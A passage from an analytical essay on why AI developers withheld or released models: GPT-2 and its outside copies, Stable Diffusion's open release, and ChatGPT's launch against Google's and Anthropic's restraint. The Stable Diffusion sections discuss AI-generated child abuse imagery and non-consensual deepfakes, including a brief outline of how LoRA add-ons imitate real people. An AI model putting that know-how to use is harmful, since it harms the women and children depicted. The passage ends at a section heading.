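His account is believable, because he had asked for objections before he knew the model was flawed. But he gave up very little, since he had already published his code and a smaller model that was still slightly larger than anything OpenAI had released by then. The episode is decent evidence that a first mover will listen to reasons for withholding a model, but it is only weak evidence that a developer whose copy worked would act on them.

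Clark's evidence about the harms of GPT-2 moved Leahy somewhat but did not change his plan. Shlegeris changed it by arguing for deference to the group, another remedy for the curse, while agreeing with Leahy that the model itself was fairly harmless. A commenter in the same discussion thought Leahy should have written to OpenAI privately instead of issuing a public ultimatum, but Shlegeris confirmed that he would not have spoken to Leahy without the public essay.

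### The copy from Brown University

On August 20, OpenAI noted that nobody had yet published a model of GPT-2's full size. Gokaslan and Cohen did so two days later.

The outsiders first had to rebuild the training data. OpenAI had said that it collected web pages linked in Reddit posts that other users liked. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues described in *OpenGPT-2* how they did the same using a public archive of Reddit. They took the links with more than three upvotes, removed Wikipedia because many tests draw on it, and extracted the text. Then they discarded non-English pages, near-duplicates and very short documents. They published the resulting dataset as OpenWebText.

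Gokaslan and Cohen adapted the code of Grover, a system that researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had built to write and detect fake news. Those researchers had followed OpenAI in withholding their largest models, but they had published their training code, which made it easier for Gokaslan and Cohen to release their own model in full. The pair changed the code to train a model the way OpenAI had trained GPT-2, and left most of the settings alone.

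They estimated that training cost about $50,000 at cloud prices. Gokaslan told Shevlane that the whole project used around $500,000 worth of free computing, but that most of it was wasted because they trained ten models and the first was the best. He thought a patient person could do it for under $10,000. Shevlane read the test scores as showing that the copy was generally slightly worse than the full GPT-2 and better than the 774-million-parameter version.

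Gokaslan and Cohen defended the release by arguing that if two master's students with no experience in language modelling could rebuild GPT-2, many others could too, so withholding it would not stop an attacker. They also argued that publishing a large language model would help defenders, because such models were the best available tool for recognising machine-written text.

The first argument was largely right about skill and too optimistic about money. Like Leahy, the students depended on Google for computing, which they got only after finding someone at Brown who knew the head of the programme. Google stood to gain, Gokaslan explained, because researchers who build on a model trained on TPUs tend to keep using TPUs, and companies that do so have to pay. After the attention Leahy had attracted, the Google team asked the students to publish quietly. Google, one of OpenAI's peers, was thus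 helping to undo the staged release while avoiding publicity for its own role.

The argument about detection is weaker. Grover's makers had reported that their largest model recognised text from Grover models with 92% accuracy. But *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reported about 95% accuracy on GPT-2's output with a detector based on RoBERTa, a Facebook model that does not generate text. That detector beat detectors of the same size based on GPT-2. Researchers mainly need samples of a generator's writing to train such a detector, and OpenAI had published about 250,000 from each version of GPT-2 in May. Having the weights does let researchers retrain the model as an attacker would and practise detecting its output.

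Even 95% accuracy is too low to rely on. Suppose a machine wrote one post in every hundred, and the detector is right 95% of the time about both human and machine posts. Among 10,000 posts, it would catch 95 of the 100 machine-written ones but also flag 495 that people wrote, so about five in six flags would be false. OpenAI estimated that a detector would need at least 99.9% accuracy in real use.

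The students' dataset, OpenWebText, probably did more for detection than their model did. Facebook used the dataset in developing RoBERTa, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral*, and OpenAI then built its detector on RoBERTa.

Nobody made Shlegeris's argument to Gokaslan and Cohen. They had written to GPT-2's authors several times with technical questions and received no answer, and they did not discuss the release with OpenAI's policy team. No one can know whether a conversation would have changed their minds, so comparing them with Leahy cannot show how much the argument mattered.

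### What OpenAI had learned by November 2019

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell University asked people how credible they found news stories written by GPT-2. OpenAI reported average scores of 6.91 out of 10 for the full model, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.07 for the 355-million version. The small gap between the two largest made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. The larger increase, 0.65 points against 0.19, had come with the August release of the 774-million version. Staged release has this weakness as a test because each decision compares the next model with one that is already public, and a series of modest steps can therefore add up to a large one that nobody assessed as a whole.

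Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies tested what extremists could do with GPT-2 by training it further on four sets of writings, from white supremacists, Marxists, jihadists and anarchists. It produced text consistent with each ideology. The extra training made the output much harder for Grover to recognise. Grover still correctly flagged a small share of it and almost never flagged human writing, so an analyst who saw even one or two per cent of a network's posts flagged would have some reason to suspect machine-generated text.

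OpenAI staff monitored websites and anonymous forums known for disinformation and hate campaigns. They saw people discussing the use of GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no sign that anyone was writing the code to do it. Most of those discussing misuse seemed to know little about the technology. Solaiman and colleagues thought press coverage of GPT-2 had prompted the discussion, which had declined by mid-May.

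The monitoring had obvious gaps. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that they could not observe governments or sophisticated criminals, and they knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models. A full-size model had also been public for only about ten weeks when OpenAI reached its conclusion, so most of the monitoring period covered only the smaller versions.

OpenAI said it was completing its original plan in order to give other developers an example of a full staged release. The senior employee admitted to Shevlane that the spread of similar models had contributed to the decision. In September the software company Salesforce had published CTRL, a model slightly larger than GPT-2 and easier to steer towards a chosen style, such as that of a Reddit forum for conspiracy theories. Salesforce had consulted the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings developers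 together, but not OpenAI's policy team.

### The decision in hindsight

Clark (2024) reviewed the decision in *Import AI 375* five years later, after leaving OpenAI for Anthropic. He wrote that every misuse on OpenAI's list had happened, but mostly with much better systems released much later, and with less serious effects than he had expected. He and his colleagues had asked what an ill-intentioned OpenAI could do with the model, although very few organisations had OpenAI's skills. Misuse became common only once products such as ChatGPT made the technology easy to use. He also regretted that OpenAI had tested so few of its claims. It had studied synthetic news, for example, but not impersonation.

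If Clark is right, OpenAI made the estimation error, by being too cautious. He also suspected that the slow release had led to more copies than an ordinary one would have, because people wanted to prove OpenAI wrong. Leahy's attraction to whatever was off limits supports this suspicion. The formula behind the curse takes the number of actors as given, but a developer that publicly withholds a model may increase that number.

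In a 2025 statement, OpenAI criticized its earlier caution over GPT-2 as out of proportion to the model's apparent power, and attributed it to an old belief that human-level AI would arrive in a single jump. It now prefers to release systems one after another and learn from each. Miles Brundage, who had worked on the GPT-2 release, accused the company of "rewriting history" (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*). He had a point, since OpenAI was already learning from each system when it published and studied small versions of GPT-2 before releasing the larger ones.

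The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, objected to treating OpenAI's decision to delay releasing its larger models as silly without understanding exactly why it was a mistake. A precaution can be sensible even if the danger never appears, and OpenAI had said from the start that it was unsure. But the delay kept most researchers from studying the larger models for months, and many of them believed they were the right people to find the risks.

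Withholding the full GPT-2 gained OpenAI a fairly short delay. Shevlane estimated that a malicious actor could have downloaded a similar model after about four to seven months. OpenAI may have had more success with its symbolic aim. In early 2020 Microsoft announced a language model with 17 billion weights but did not publish them, and the OpenAI employee attributed that decision to concern about machine-written text.

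### GPT-3 and AlphaFold 3

Students with a sponsor could afford to rebuild GPT-2. Its successor, GPT-3, had 175 billion weights and cost at least ten times as much to train. OpenAI described it in May 2020 and soon began selling access through its own service. The company now gave three reasons for keeping the weights, only one of them about safety: the income would pay for research, few outsiders could run so large a model, and a service allowed it to cut off abusive customers.

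Leahy was again among those who set out to copy the model, this time GPT-3. In July 2020, thirteen months after his refusal, he co-founded EleutherAI, a group of volunteers. On The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Currents 033*, he said that the group had begun as a joke among friends and intended to train a full-size model of the GPT-3 type and release it openly. The biographical article *Connor Leahy* dates the group's first models to March 2021, its 6-billion-weight GPT-J to June 2021, and a 20-billion-weight model to February 2022. All were far smaller than GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights. In July 2022, an international research project released BLOOM, the first model of GPT-3's size that anyone could download.

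Leahy had not simply gone back on his word. In 2019 he had agreed to give OpenAI time because it was worried, but by 2020 the company was selling a model it withheld. Nor had one good conversation made him a supporter of withholding in general.

AlphaFold 3, from Google DeepMind, predicts the shapes of proteins and how they bind to other molecules, including drugs. When the company described the model in May 2024, it offered scientists a limited web service for non-commercial work and no code. The main reason it gave was commercial. Pushmeet Kohli, who led the company's scientific research, said DeepMind had to balance access for scientists against the drug discovery business of its sister company, Isomorphic Labs.

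The start-up Chai Discovery released a comparable model, Chai-1, that September. In November, Google published AlphaFold 3's code for non-commercial use, and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released Boltz-1 with few restrictions. *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026) credits Google's handling of AlphaFold 3 with spurring the Boltz-1 project.

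| Withheld model | Copy | Time from announcement to copy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, full version | OpenGPT-2 | 6 months |
| GPT-3 | GPT-J, far smaller | about 1 year |
| GPT-3 | BLOOM, full size | about 2 years |
| AlphaFold 3 | Chai-1 | 4 months |
| AlphaFold 3 | Boltz-1 | 6 months |

The copies did not match the originals in every respect. *PoseX* (2025) calls Boltz-1's performance competitive, but the antiviral study rates AlphaFold 3 above both Boltz-1 and its successor, Boltz-2, at predicting protein structure. The copies are easier to use and share, though. *Blitz* (2026) describes a method for speeding up such models. In October 2026, it could publish the weights derived from Boltz-2 but not those derived from AlphaFold 3, which outsiders still have to obtain from Google on non-commercial terms.

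Model size explains much of the difference in how long rebuilding took, since hardly anyone outside a large company could pay to train a GPT-3. The developer's motive for withholding a model affected the ethics of copying it more than the speed. Rebuilding AlphaFold 3, for example, mainly overrode a company's commercial interest, and the unilateralist's curse has little bearing on that.

### The five tests applied to the GPT-2 copies

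Leahy at first doubted that OpenAI shared his aim but came to believe that it did. He expected less harm from publication than OpenAI's staff did. He stood to gain attention, and had already received a good deal of it when he changed his plan. His response to his peers' reasons, the fourth test, was close to what Bostrom and colleagues recommend. The fifth test hardly applies, because he never published the full-size copy.

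Gokaslan and Cohen also seem to have shared OpenAI's aim. They said they wanted to counter the abuse of language models, but they disagreed with OpenAI about whether withholding models would prevent it. They knew OpenAI's published reasons and rejected them without the kind of discussion that Leahy had. They gained a reputation but no obvious income, while Google stood to gain customers.

Their release made a model of GPT-2's full size available 75 days before OpenAI's own, but only a few weeks before Salesforce released one. No one is known to have used those weeks to do harm. The benefits were modest too, apart from the dataset, which people downloaded about 1.2 million times in February 2023 alone. This case is structurally much closer to the curse than Clearview was, because several well-meaning groups estimated the danger differently and one group's release settled the matter for all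 of them. But on the evidence so far, the most optimistic group judged the danger of GPT-2 better than OpenAI did.

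## Why did Stability AI release an image generator that anyone could download?

Stable Diffusion, which the London start-up Stability AI published in August 2022, has a worse record than the copies of GPT-2. It turns a written description into a picture, and anyone with a good home computer could download it and run it privately. At the time, OpenAI was admitting people in batches to a similar system, DALL-E 2, and Google had described two of its own without letting the public use either.

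### The risks OpenAI and Google named

Before announcing DALL-E 2 in April 2022, OpenAI asked 23 outside researchers to look for flaws, and they advised the company to start with trusted users only. Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022) put the first group at about 400 people, including OpenAI's staff and board members, academics and artists. None of them could use the pictures commercially.

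By July, OpenAI was blocking requests for violent, adult and political images and for the likenesses of public figures, according to its *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022). It had also removed the most explicit pictures from the training data. When its researchers tried to filter out sexual content, they found that the model drew fewer women overall.

Every DALL·E 2 request passed through OpenAI's servers, so the company could count abuse. Jang (2022) reported in *DALL·E 2 research preview update* that, after users had created 3 million images, OpenAI had flagged fewer than 0.05% of those downloaded or shared publicly. Human reviewers confirmed about 30% of the flags, or fewer than 15 violations per 100,000 downloaded or shared images. But OpenAI had picked these users by hand and asked them not to share realistic faces, so the rate is a poor guide to what the public would do.

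Google announced its Imagen generator in May and a second, Parti, in June. *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (2022), the paper on Imagen, said that people could use such systems for harassment and misinformation, and that Imagen reproduced stereotypes about skin tone and gender. Some of Imagen's training data came from LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images in which outside researchers had found pornography and racist slurs. Google's team cited those findings as a reason Imagen was unsuitable for the public, and released neither the code nor a demonstration.

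Parti's developers came closest to predicting what followed. In *Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation* (2022), they suggested that invisible watermarks could help expose fake photographs, but noted that a watermark would not protect someone whose likeness a user had copied without consent. They had filtered their main training data heavily. Adding LAION-400M later improved the pictures but also led the model to produce sexual images in some contexts. The team withheld the model, code and data, and used animals instead of people in many of its demonstrations.

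Some of these were reasons for delay, since a developer can reduce bias or clean up its data before a launch. The companies also had commercial reasons. Parmy Olson, a Bloomberg columnist writing in the Taipei Times, thought the large firms were secretive as much to protect their intellectual property as to protect the public. From July, OpenAI was charging $15 for about 460 DALL-E pictures. Still, both companies had publicly named the main dangers before Stability AI released anything.

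### Who built Stable Diffusion

Stability AI paid for the computing, but the method came from academics. Patrick Esser of Runway, a video software start-up, and Robin Rombach of LMU Munich led the project. The project built on *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, which came out with its code in December 2021.

A diffusion model learns by adding random noise to pictures and then predicting how to remove it. To make a new picture, it starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, guided by the user's description. This is slow if the model works on every pixel. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, contains 786,432 numbers. Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of 16,384 numbers, 48 times fewer, and expands the result at the end. This compression is largely why it could run on a home graphics card while its rivals' systems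 ran in data centres.

The training data came from LAION-5B, a new collection by the German non-profit LAION. It listed 5.85 billion captioned images and was 14 times larger than the LAION collection that had concerned Google. The developers used a subset that a program had selected for beauty. Mostaque, Stability AI's founder, put the market price of the training run at about $600,000, a small sum for a technology company but far beyond a student's budget.

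Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* credited insights from DALL-E 2 and Imagen. OpenAI and Google had withheld these models but published how they worked, which helped others build substitutes. OpenAI had warned that even a limited preview could spur other developers to invest in the technology.

### From research release to public download

On August 10, Stability AI announced that it would give the weights to researchers who applied, about 1,000 of them according to the French site ActuIA. More than 10,000 other people were already testing the model through the chat service Discord and making 1.7 million images a day.

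The restricted stage failed quickly when someone leaked the model and users of the forum 4chan began making pornographic pictures and nude images of celebrities. Stability AI published the weights for everyone on August 22, after a staged release of 12 days, compared with about nine months for OpenAI's GPT-2.

Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* describes two safeguards that came with the public version. One was a licence that allowed commercial use but banned certain purposes, such as breaking the law or generating false information. Anyone passing the model on had to include the same terms. The other was a program that checked each finished picture and removed unwanted ones, such as sexual images. It was on by default, but users could adjust it or switch it off, as the company said in the announcement.

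Neither safeguard gave Stability AI control over a determined user. The company could refuse a sexual or violent prompt on DreamStudio, its paid website, but it could not detect when someone broke the licence on their own computer.

### Why nobody could take it back

The weights fit in a file of about 4 gigabytes, roughly the size of a film, and the model runs offline, so Stability AI could not recall downloaded copies or disable them remotely.

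Two months after Stability AI released the kind of model that OpenAI and Google had withheld, its partner Runway did the same to it. Stability AI was delaying version 1.5 while it worked on safety, but Runway published that version in October 2022. Stability AI asked Hugging Face, the site hosting the file, to remove it, then withdrew the request.

In November, Stability AI filtered sexual images out of the training data for version 2.0. Users complained about the results, and in December the company loosened the filter for version 2.1. People who wanted sexual images could still use the older versions. Runway removed its copy of version 1.5 from Hugging Face in August 2024, but others had re-uploaded it. Some months later, people were still downloading it from the site more than 3 million times a month.

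Stability AI has since tightened its terms further. Its *Stable Safety* states that the licence for its most capable models prohibits unlawful or exploitative use. The company has also joined an industry alliance against child sexual exploitation.

### Mostaque's argument

Emad Mostaque, a former hedge fund manager, defended the release mainly in terms of who should control these models. He told Olson that it should not be "a bunch of self-appointed people in Palo Alto". In The Decoder's *Open Source DALL-E "Stable Diffusion" is now available via website* (2022), he called many AI enthusiasts paternalistic for not trusting society.

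This disagreement is about values, so better forecasts of misuse would not have settled it. Olson had some sympathy with Mostaque's view but replied that democracy also needs governance. Mostaque said he had relied on several thousand developers and supporters, who discussed on Discord when it would be safe to release the model. That was wider consultation than most companies attempt, but the participants wanted to use the model, and the women whose faces others would put into it had no say.

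Mostaque also predicted that 99% of users would have good intentions. He thought people would learn to distrust pictures and developers would build countermeasures. He said "harms will be negated" as billions of people use the technology.

Even if the 99% figure was right, about 2,000 of the 200,000 developers who had downloaded or licensed the model by the autumn had bad intentions, and each of them could make any number of pictures. Distrust of photographs protects people from being deceived, but it does little for a schoolgirl whose classmates are sharing a fake nude of her, because the picture can humiliate her even if everyone knows it is fake.

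His last argument was that "the instability and chaos was coming anyway". He said developers in Russia had already replicated the model. Olson was uneasy about the release but agreed that someone else would have done it.

### What the company gained

Stability AI planned to earn money by charging for special access and selling licences to generate famous characters. Its web service, DreamStudio, gave new users free credits and then charged about a cent per image. By the autumn, DreamStudio had a million registered users, who had made more than 170 million images.

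On October 17, eight weeks after publishing the weights, the company announced that it had raised $101 million from investors led by Coatue, Lightspeed and O'Shaughnessy Ventures. In August, Mostaque had told TechCrunch that only his 75 employees had voting rights, and "no billionaires, big funds, governments". Openness was part of the company's appeal to investors. A Coatue partner told VentureBeat that open-source AI could unlock human creativity, and VentureBeat wrote that openness distinguished Stable Diffusion from its competitors. If Stability AI had launched another closed website, it would have been a late rival to OpenAI and to Midjourney, a popular image service that had opened to the public in July.

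None of this proves that Mostaque's principles were a pretence, because Stability AI had reason to release the image generator whether it was acting on principle or out of self-interest. Mostaque had said that the company would be profitable from the start, but it was short of money by the time he resigned in March 2024.

### Did Stable Diffusion end DALL-E 2's waiting list?

OpenAI dropped the waiting list on September 28, 37 days after Stability AI published the weights. The order of events in 2022 makes it doubtful that Stability AI's release caused OpenAI's decision.

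| Date | OpenAI | Other developers |
|---|---|---|
| April | DALL-E 2 opens to a few hundred people | |
| May 18 | Up to 1,000 new users a week | |
| Mid-July | | Midjourney opens to everyone |
| July 20 | Invitations to 1 million people begin | |
| August 10 | | Stable Diffusion goes to researchers |
| August 22 | | Stable Diffusion's weights go public |
| September 28 | Waiting list ends | |
| November 3 | Developers can build DALL-E into their apps | |

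OpenAI's pace changed most in July, before the research release. OpenAI had been admitting 1,000 people a week, a rate at which a million would have taken about 19 years, and it now planned to invite a million within weeks. DALL-E had 1.5 million users by late September, so ending the waitlist then was a fairly small further step.

OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) attributed the removal of the waitlist to better filters and new ways of detecting misuse. OpenAI would be unlikely to say publicly that it was responding to a competitor, however, and VentureBeat reported the news alongside the growth of more accessible rivals, including Midjourney and Stable Diffusion. In the spring, Miles Brundage, then OpenAI's head of policy research, had told Vox that some of the researchers were keen to release DALL-E 2 because they saw others catching up.

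Rivalry probably sped up OpenAI's schedule, but Stable Diffusion could have brought the last step forward by only weeks or months. OpenAI and Google widened access to their services without publishing their models' weights. Google began selling access to Imagen through its cloud service in 2023 and never released Parti. Microsoft planned to put DALL-E 2 into a Bing website and a design app, The Wall Street Journal reported.

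### Child sexual abuse imagery

The public debate of August 2022 barely touched on the gravest harm, the use of image generators to make sexual images of children. In June 2023, researchers at Stanford and the child-safety group Thorn reported that realistic computer-generated images made up less than 1% of the files in a sample from known child-abuse communities, but that this share had grown steadily since August 2022, when Stable Diffusion came out.

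David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory then examined the training data. LAION-5B lists the web addresses of images, with a score for how likely each one is to be unsafe. Thiel had a matching service compare the high-scoring images with digital fingerprints of known abuse images, so that nobody at Stanford had to view them. In December 2023 he reported 3,226 suspected entries, or roughly one in every 1.8 million images. Outside organisations had confirmed about 1,000 of them. The total is probably an undercount, because fingerprints catch only pictures that investigators already know and many of the links no longer worked. LAION withdrew the collection and published a cleaned version the following August.

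Thiel did not think these few images were the main reason the models could produce such material. A model that has learned from adult pornography and ordinary photographs of children can combine the two. Stability AI's removal of sexual images from the later training data was therefore more useful than searching only for illegal pictures would have been.

Since 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds abuse imagery and works to remove it, has counted the AI-generated abuse imagery its analysts find. Its counts cover images realistic enough for UK law to treat as photographs. IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* reports 4,586 such images for 2025, about 1% of the 449,298 abuse images the charity recorded that year. The AI images were more likely to be in the most severe category, at 23% compared with 15%.

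Video grew much faster. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) records 3,443 AI videos in 2025, compared with 13 the year before. IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports that images and videos together rose by only 14%, which implies that still images fell by about a third. They then rose again, to 6,310 in the first half of 2026, according to Pandey's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026), which gives a slightly different figure of 4,512 for the whole of 2025.

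These numbers depend on where analysts looked as well as on how much material exists, and one offender can post hundreds of pictures at once. The totals also don't show which model made each image. Closed services can fail too, as xAI's chatbot Grok did with its image editing. The best evidence against open weights is the IWF's finding that offenders retrained models on photographs of real victims to produce new abuse images of the same children. A developer that kept its weights on its own servers could have refused to allow that.

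Children are also reporting fakes of themselves. *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves*, from the charity IWF, records 397 reports in 2025 in which a child believed at least some of the imagery was fake, and 420 in the first six months of 2026. Some of these involve ordinary editing software instead of AI.

### Downloadable models of real people

Retraining also lets users generate images of a particular adult. With a technique called low-rank adaptation (LoRA), they leave the original model unchanged and train a small add-on file that steers it towards one face. The training takes as few as 20 photographs, about 15 minutes and a powerful consumer graphics card.

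In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), the Oxford researchers Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt collected the records of every model tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a site where people share image models. They found 34,439, which users had downloaded almost 15 million times between November 2022 and the end of 2024. One person had uploaded 975 of them. Some of the people targeted were not widely known, including one Instagram user with fewer than 10,000 followers.

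The researchers gathered 15,349 reasonably popular models from Civitai and Hugging Face whose names mentioned Stable Diffusion or Flux, a newer open generator. They read the names and descriptions and labelled about 2,080 as imitations of real people. Of these, 96% targeted women, and the researchers found no sign that any of the people imitated had consented.

The researchers did not generate images with these models, for ethical reasons, so they could not count the sexual images that users had produced. Only 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models carried the tag "sexy", and far fewer had explicit tags, but uploaders had a reason to hide what a model was for because Civitai banned sexual depictions of real people. The count also leaves out anything that people shared privately.

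Stable Diffusion was only part of the cause. In the closer sample, 7% of its variants imitated real people, compared with 29% of Flux variants, and uploads jumped when Flux appeared in August 2024. Rombach, Esser and other creators of Stable Diffusion had left their earlier employers and founded Black Forest Labs, which made Flux. Because the same few researchers were behind both models, it is harder to argue that all this would have happened without them.

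Hosting sites also made a difference. Among the Stable Diffusion variants in the sample, Civitai hosted 799 imitations and Hugging Face hosted 11. In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, Civitai banned models of real people altogether. The news site 404 Media found that users had moved more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face by July.

### What people made with it

Within a week of the release, users had built a free interface and a prototype Photoshop plug-in, and had written instructions for running the model on a Mac. In *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*, Willison (2022) was most impressed by a feature that turned a crude sketch into a finished painting with the same layout. Willison had never managed to control the composition of a DALL-E picture so precisely with words alone.

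The release gave researchers a model they could inspect and modify. *SDXL* (2023), which describes a later version, cites a study that reconstructed what people were looking at from their brain activity, and another that used diffusion models to design software interfaces. Scientists could have done some of this through a paid service, but not the work that required changing the model's internals.

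Openness also exposed faults in the model's training data. Thiel could find abuse images in LAION-5B because LAION had published its list of image links, while no outsider could run the same check on DALL-E 2's training data. Publishing the data would have provided this benefit even if Stability AI had withheld the model's weights.

Many artists regarded the release as a loss. The developers had trained the model on millions of copyrighted pictures without asking their creators, and it could now compete with them for work. Willison compared using it to eating meat, which someone might enjoy while respecting those who refuse. But OpenAI had also taken its training images from the web, so the artists' complaint applies to image generators in general and only partly to the decision to publish one.

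### The five tests applied to Stable Diffusion

Like its peers, Stability AI wanted to limit harm. It consulted lawyers and ethics staff at Hugging Face, wrote a licence that banned some uses and added a filter. But Mostaque also wanted to take control of the technology away from the companies that were withholding it, an aim those companies could not share.

Mostaque also predicted that widespread use would cancel out the harm, which has so far been wrong for the women and children in the fake images. His peers, especially Parti's developers, made better forecasts. But his error was probably not decisive. He told Olson that he worried more about public access to AI than about the harm his software could cause, and he might well have published the model even with a more accurate forecast.

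The private gain was large and quick, at least in funding and fame.

Months before the release, Google had published its reasons for withholding Imagen and Parti, including faults in LAION's earlier collection. Stability AI trained on the successor to that collection and relied on a removable filter to deal with the results. When the model leaked to 4chan, people misused it for sexual images within days, as had been feared, but Stability AI did not change course. It became more cautious only with later versions, when it tried to withhold something itself.

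Mostaque and Olson were probably right that somebody else would have released a similar model. The method and the data were public, and a training run cost less than a million dollars. A weaker free generator, Craiyon, was already available when Stable Diffusion appeared. In December 2022 the South Korean company Kakao Brain published the weights of Karlo, which it had modelled on DALL-E 2, although Stable Diffusion's success may have encouraged that release. A reasonable guess is that Stability AI made a good downloadable generator available between a few months and a year sooner than it would otherwise have arrived.

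The harm attributable to the release is therefore the abuse during that period, plus whatever followed from the head start it gave people who build and share add-ons. Civitai opened less than three months after the weights came out. Most of the uploads in the Oxford count came later, when a comparable model would probably have existed anyway.

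## Why did OpenAI launch ChatGPT while Google and Anthropic held their chatbots back?

In the summer of 2022, OpenAI was one of the companies limiting access to image generators. But on November 30 it moved first, opening its chatbot, ChatGPT, to the public for free. Google had let only small groups try its own chatbot, LaMDA. Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded in 2021, had not released its chatbot, Claude.

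Unlike Stable Diffusion, ChatGPT ran only on OpenAI's servers. OpenAI could therefore change it or shut it down, but the company could not reverse its competitors' response to the launch.

### What each company had in 2022

Programmers could already pay to use most of the technology in ChatGPT before it launched. In *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023), Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on making AI do what its users want, said the same basic models had been available to developers for almost a year. OpenAI built ChatGPT from GPT-3.5, an improved version of GPT-3, by asking people which of the model's replies they preferred and training it to produce more like them. It had made an earlier model, InstructGPT, in much the same way, and for ChatGPT it added examples of conversations. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, said the new model scored about the same as its predecessors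 on standard tests but was easier to use.

OpenAI was also withholding a better model, GPT-4. The company's president, Greg Brockman, recalled in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that it had finished training around August. OpenAI did not release it to the public until the following March.

In August 2022, Google began letting people in the United States register to try LaMDA through an app called AI Test Kitchen. The app offered three narrow demonstrations, one of which kept the conversation on dogs. Google's executives told staff that its models were just as capable as OpenAI's. But Schulman thought LaMDA and its predecessor Meena were meant more for playing characters and having fun than for practical work such as reorganising code, according to TwinMind's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, a summary of an interview with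 him. Google may therefore have been withholding a less useful product than the one OpenAI released.

Anthropic, which then had about 50 employees, finished training Claude that summer. According to Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic, the AI Company*, chief executive Dario Amodei considered the model far more powerful than anything he had seen before.

Unlike Google and Anthropic, Meta had released a chatbot, BlenderBot, which flopped, and another language model, Galactica, which it took down after three days. Roose (2023) reported in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race* that these failures made some OpenAI employees doubt that ChatGPT would succeed.

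### Google feared for its reputation

Google explained why it had held back at a staff meeting in December, after the launch. One popular question was whether Google had missed an opportunity, since it had had LaMDA for a while. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, and Jeff Dean, the head of AI, replied that mistakes would hurt Google more because people have to trust its answers, as Newsio (2022) reported. They named bias, toxic language and invented facts as unsolved problems. They also said that Google had to move "more conservatively than a small startup" because of the "reputational risk", according to Techyes (2022).

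A false answer can mislead a user and embarrass the company, so a company may hold a chatbot back for fear of either or both. The comparison with a start-up points mostly to embarrassment, because a false answer does a user the same damage whichever company gives it. But Google's search engine had billions of users and ChatGPT had about a million, so the same error rate at Google could have misled far more people.

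Google also had a business to protect. 9to5Google (2022) noted that some people in the industry thought chatbots could replace its search engine. A chatbot that answers a question directly leaves less room for the links and advertisements that earn Google money. The evidence that this influenced the decision is circumstantial. Mollman (2023) reported that in March 2023 executives were still assuring employees that Bard, Google's new chatbot, was "not search". They may have wanted to protect the search business, or just wanted people to forgive the chatbot's mistakes.

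### Anthropic feared a race

Anthropic's employees debated on Slack whether to release Claude. Those who wanted to wait worried that if it succeeded, other laboratories would rush out their own chatbots and spend less time testing them, according to Singh (2026), in *Anthropic*. Amodei shared enough of this fear to hold Claude back and continue internal safety tests.

He gave the same reason on a podcast in 2026, saying Anthropic had worried about starting an arms race that would leave too little time to build the systems safely. NDTV reported that he thought the world "gained a few months" and Anthropic probably gave up the lead in consumer AI.

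This is Anthropic's own account, and the company has benefited from it. Perrigo found that many people concerned with AI safety took the decision to hold back Claude as a sign that Anthropic put safety ahead of money. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical post about the company, argues that its leaders also gave early investors and staff the impression that Anthropic would not push the limits of AI capability, which it later did. That is a fair reason to distrust Anthropic's broader promises, but holding back Claude was still a real sacrifice, because a start-up with almost no public profile gave up the chance to launch first.

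### A chatbot in two weeks

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4 early in 2023, along with a few chatbots that would let people try it. Roose reported that in mid-November an executive told employees to release a chatbot based on an older model within two weeks. Some of the company's leaders worried that rivals would release their own chatbots before GPT-4 was ready. They also thought that users' feedback on the older model would help improve GPT-4.

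Roose's sources were anonymous. In public, OpenAI has given reasons that have less to do with competition. In its launch announcement, the company said it wanted to learn about the model's strengths and weaknesses from users. Brockman told Stratechery that he had wanted to test the systems for serving a large language model before GPT-4 needed them. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said on an OpenAI podcast (2025) that the approaching holidays had pushed the team to get something out. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI execs shocked by ChatGPT’s popularity* (2023) adds that executives described the public release as a last resort after earlier setbacks.

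These reasons are compatible, but only the fear of rivals easily explains why OpenAI, months from launching a better model, suddenly gave its staff two weeks to release ChatGPT. A desire for feedback would have justified a release at almost any time.

If that fear was about Google or Anthropic, it was probably mistaken. Google was limiting LaMDA to small trials, and Anthropic had decided not to go first. But Anthropic had not announced that it was holding back, so its restraint could do little to reassure OpenAI. Outsiders have speculated that somebody at OpenAI had heard how good Claude was. If so, Claude may have helped to start a race, even though Anthropic had withheld it to avoid one.

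### A misjudgment of popularity

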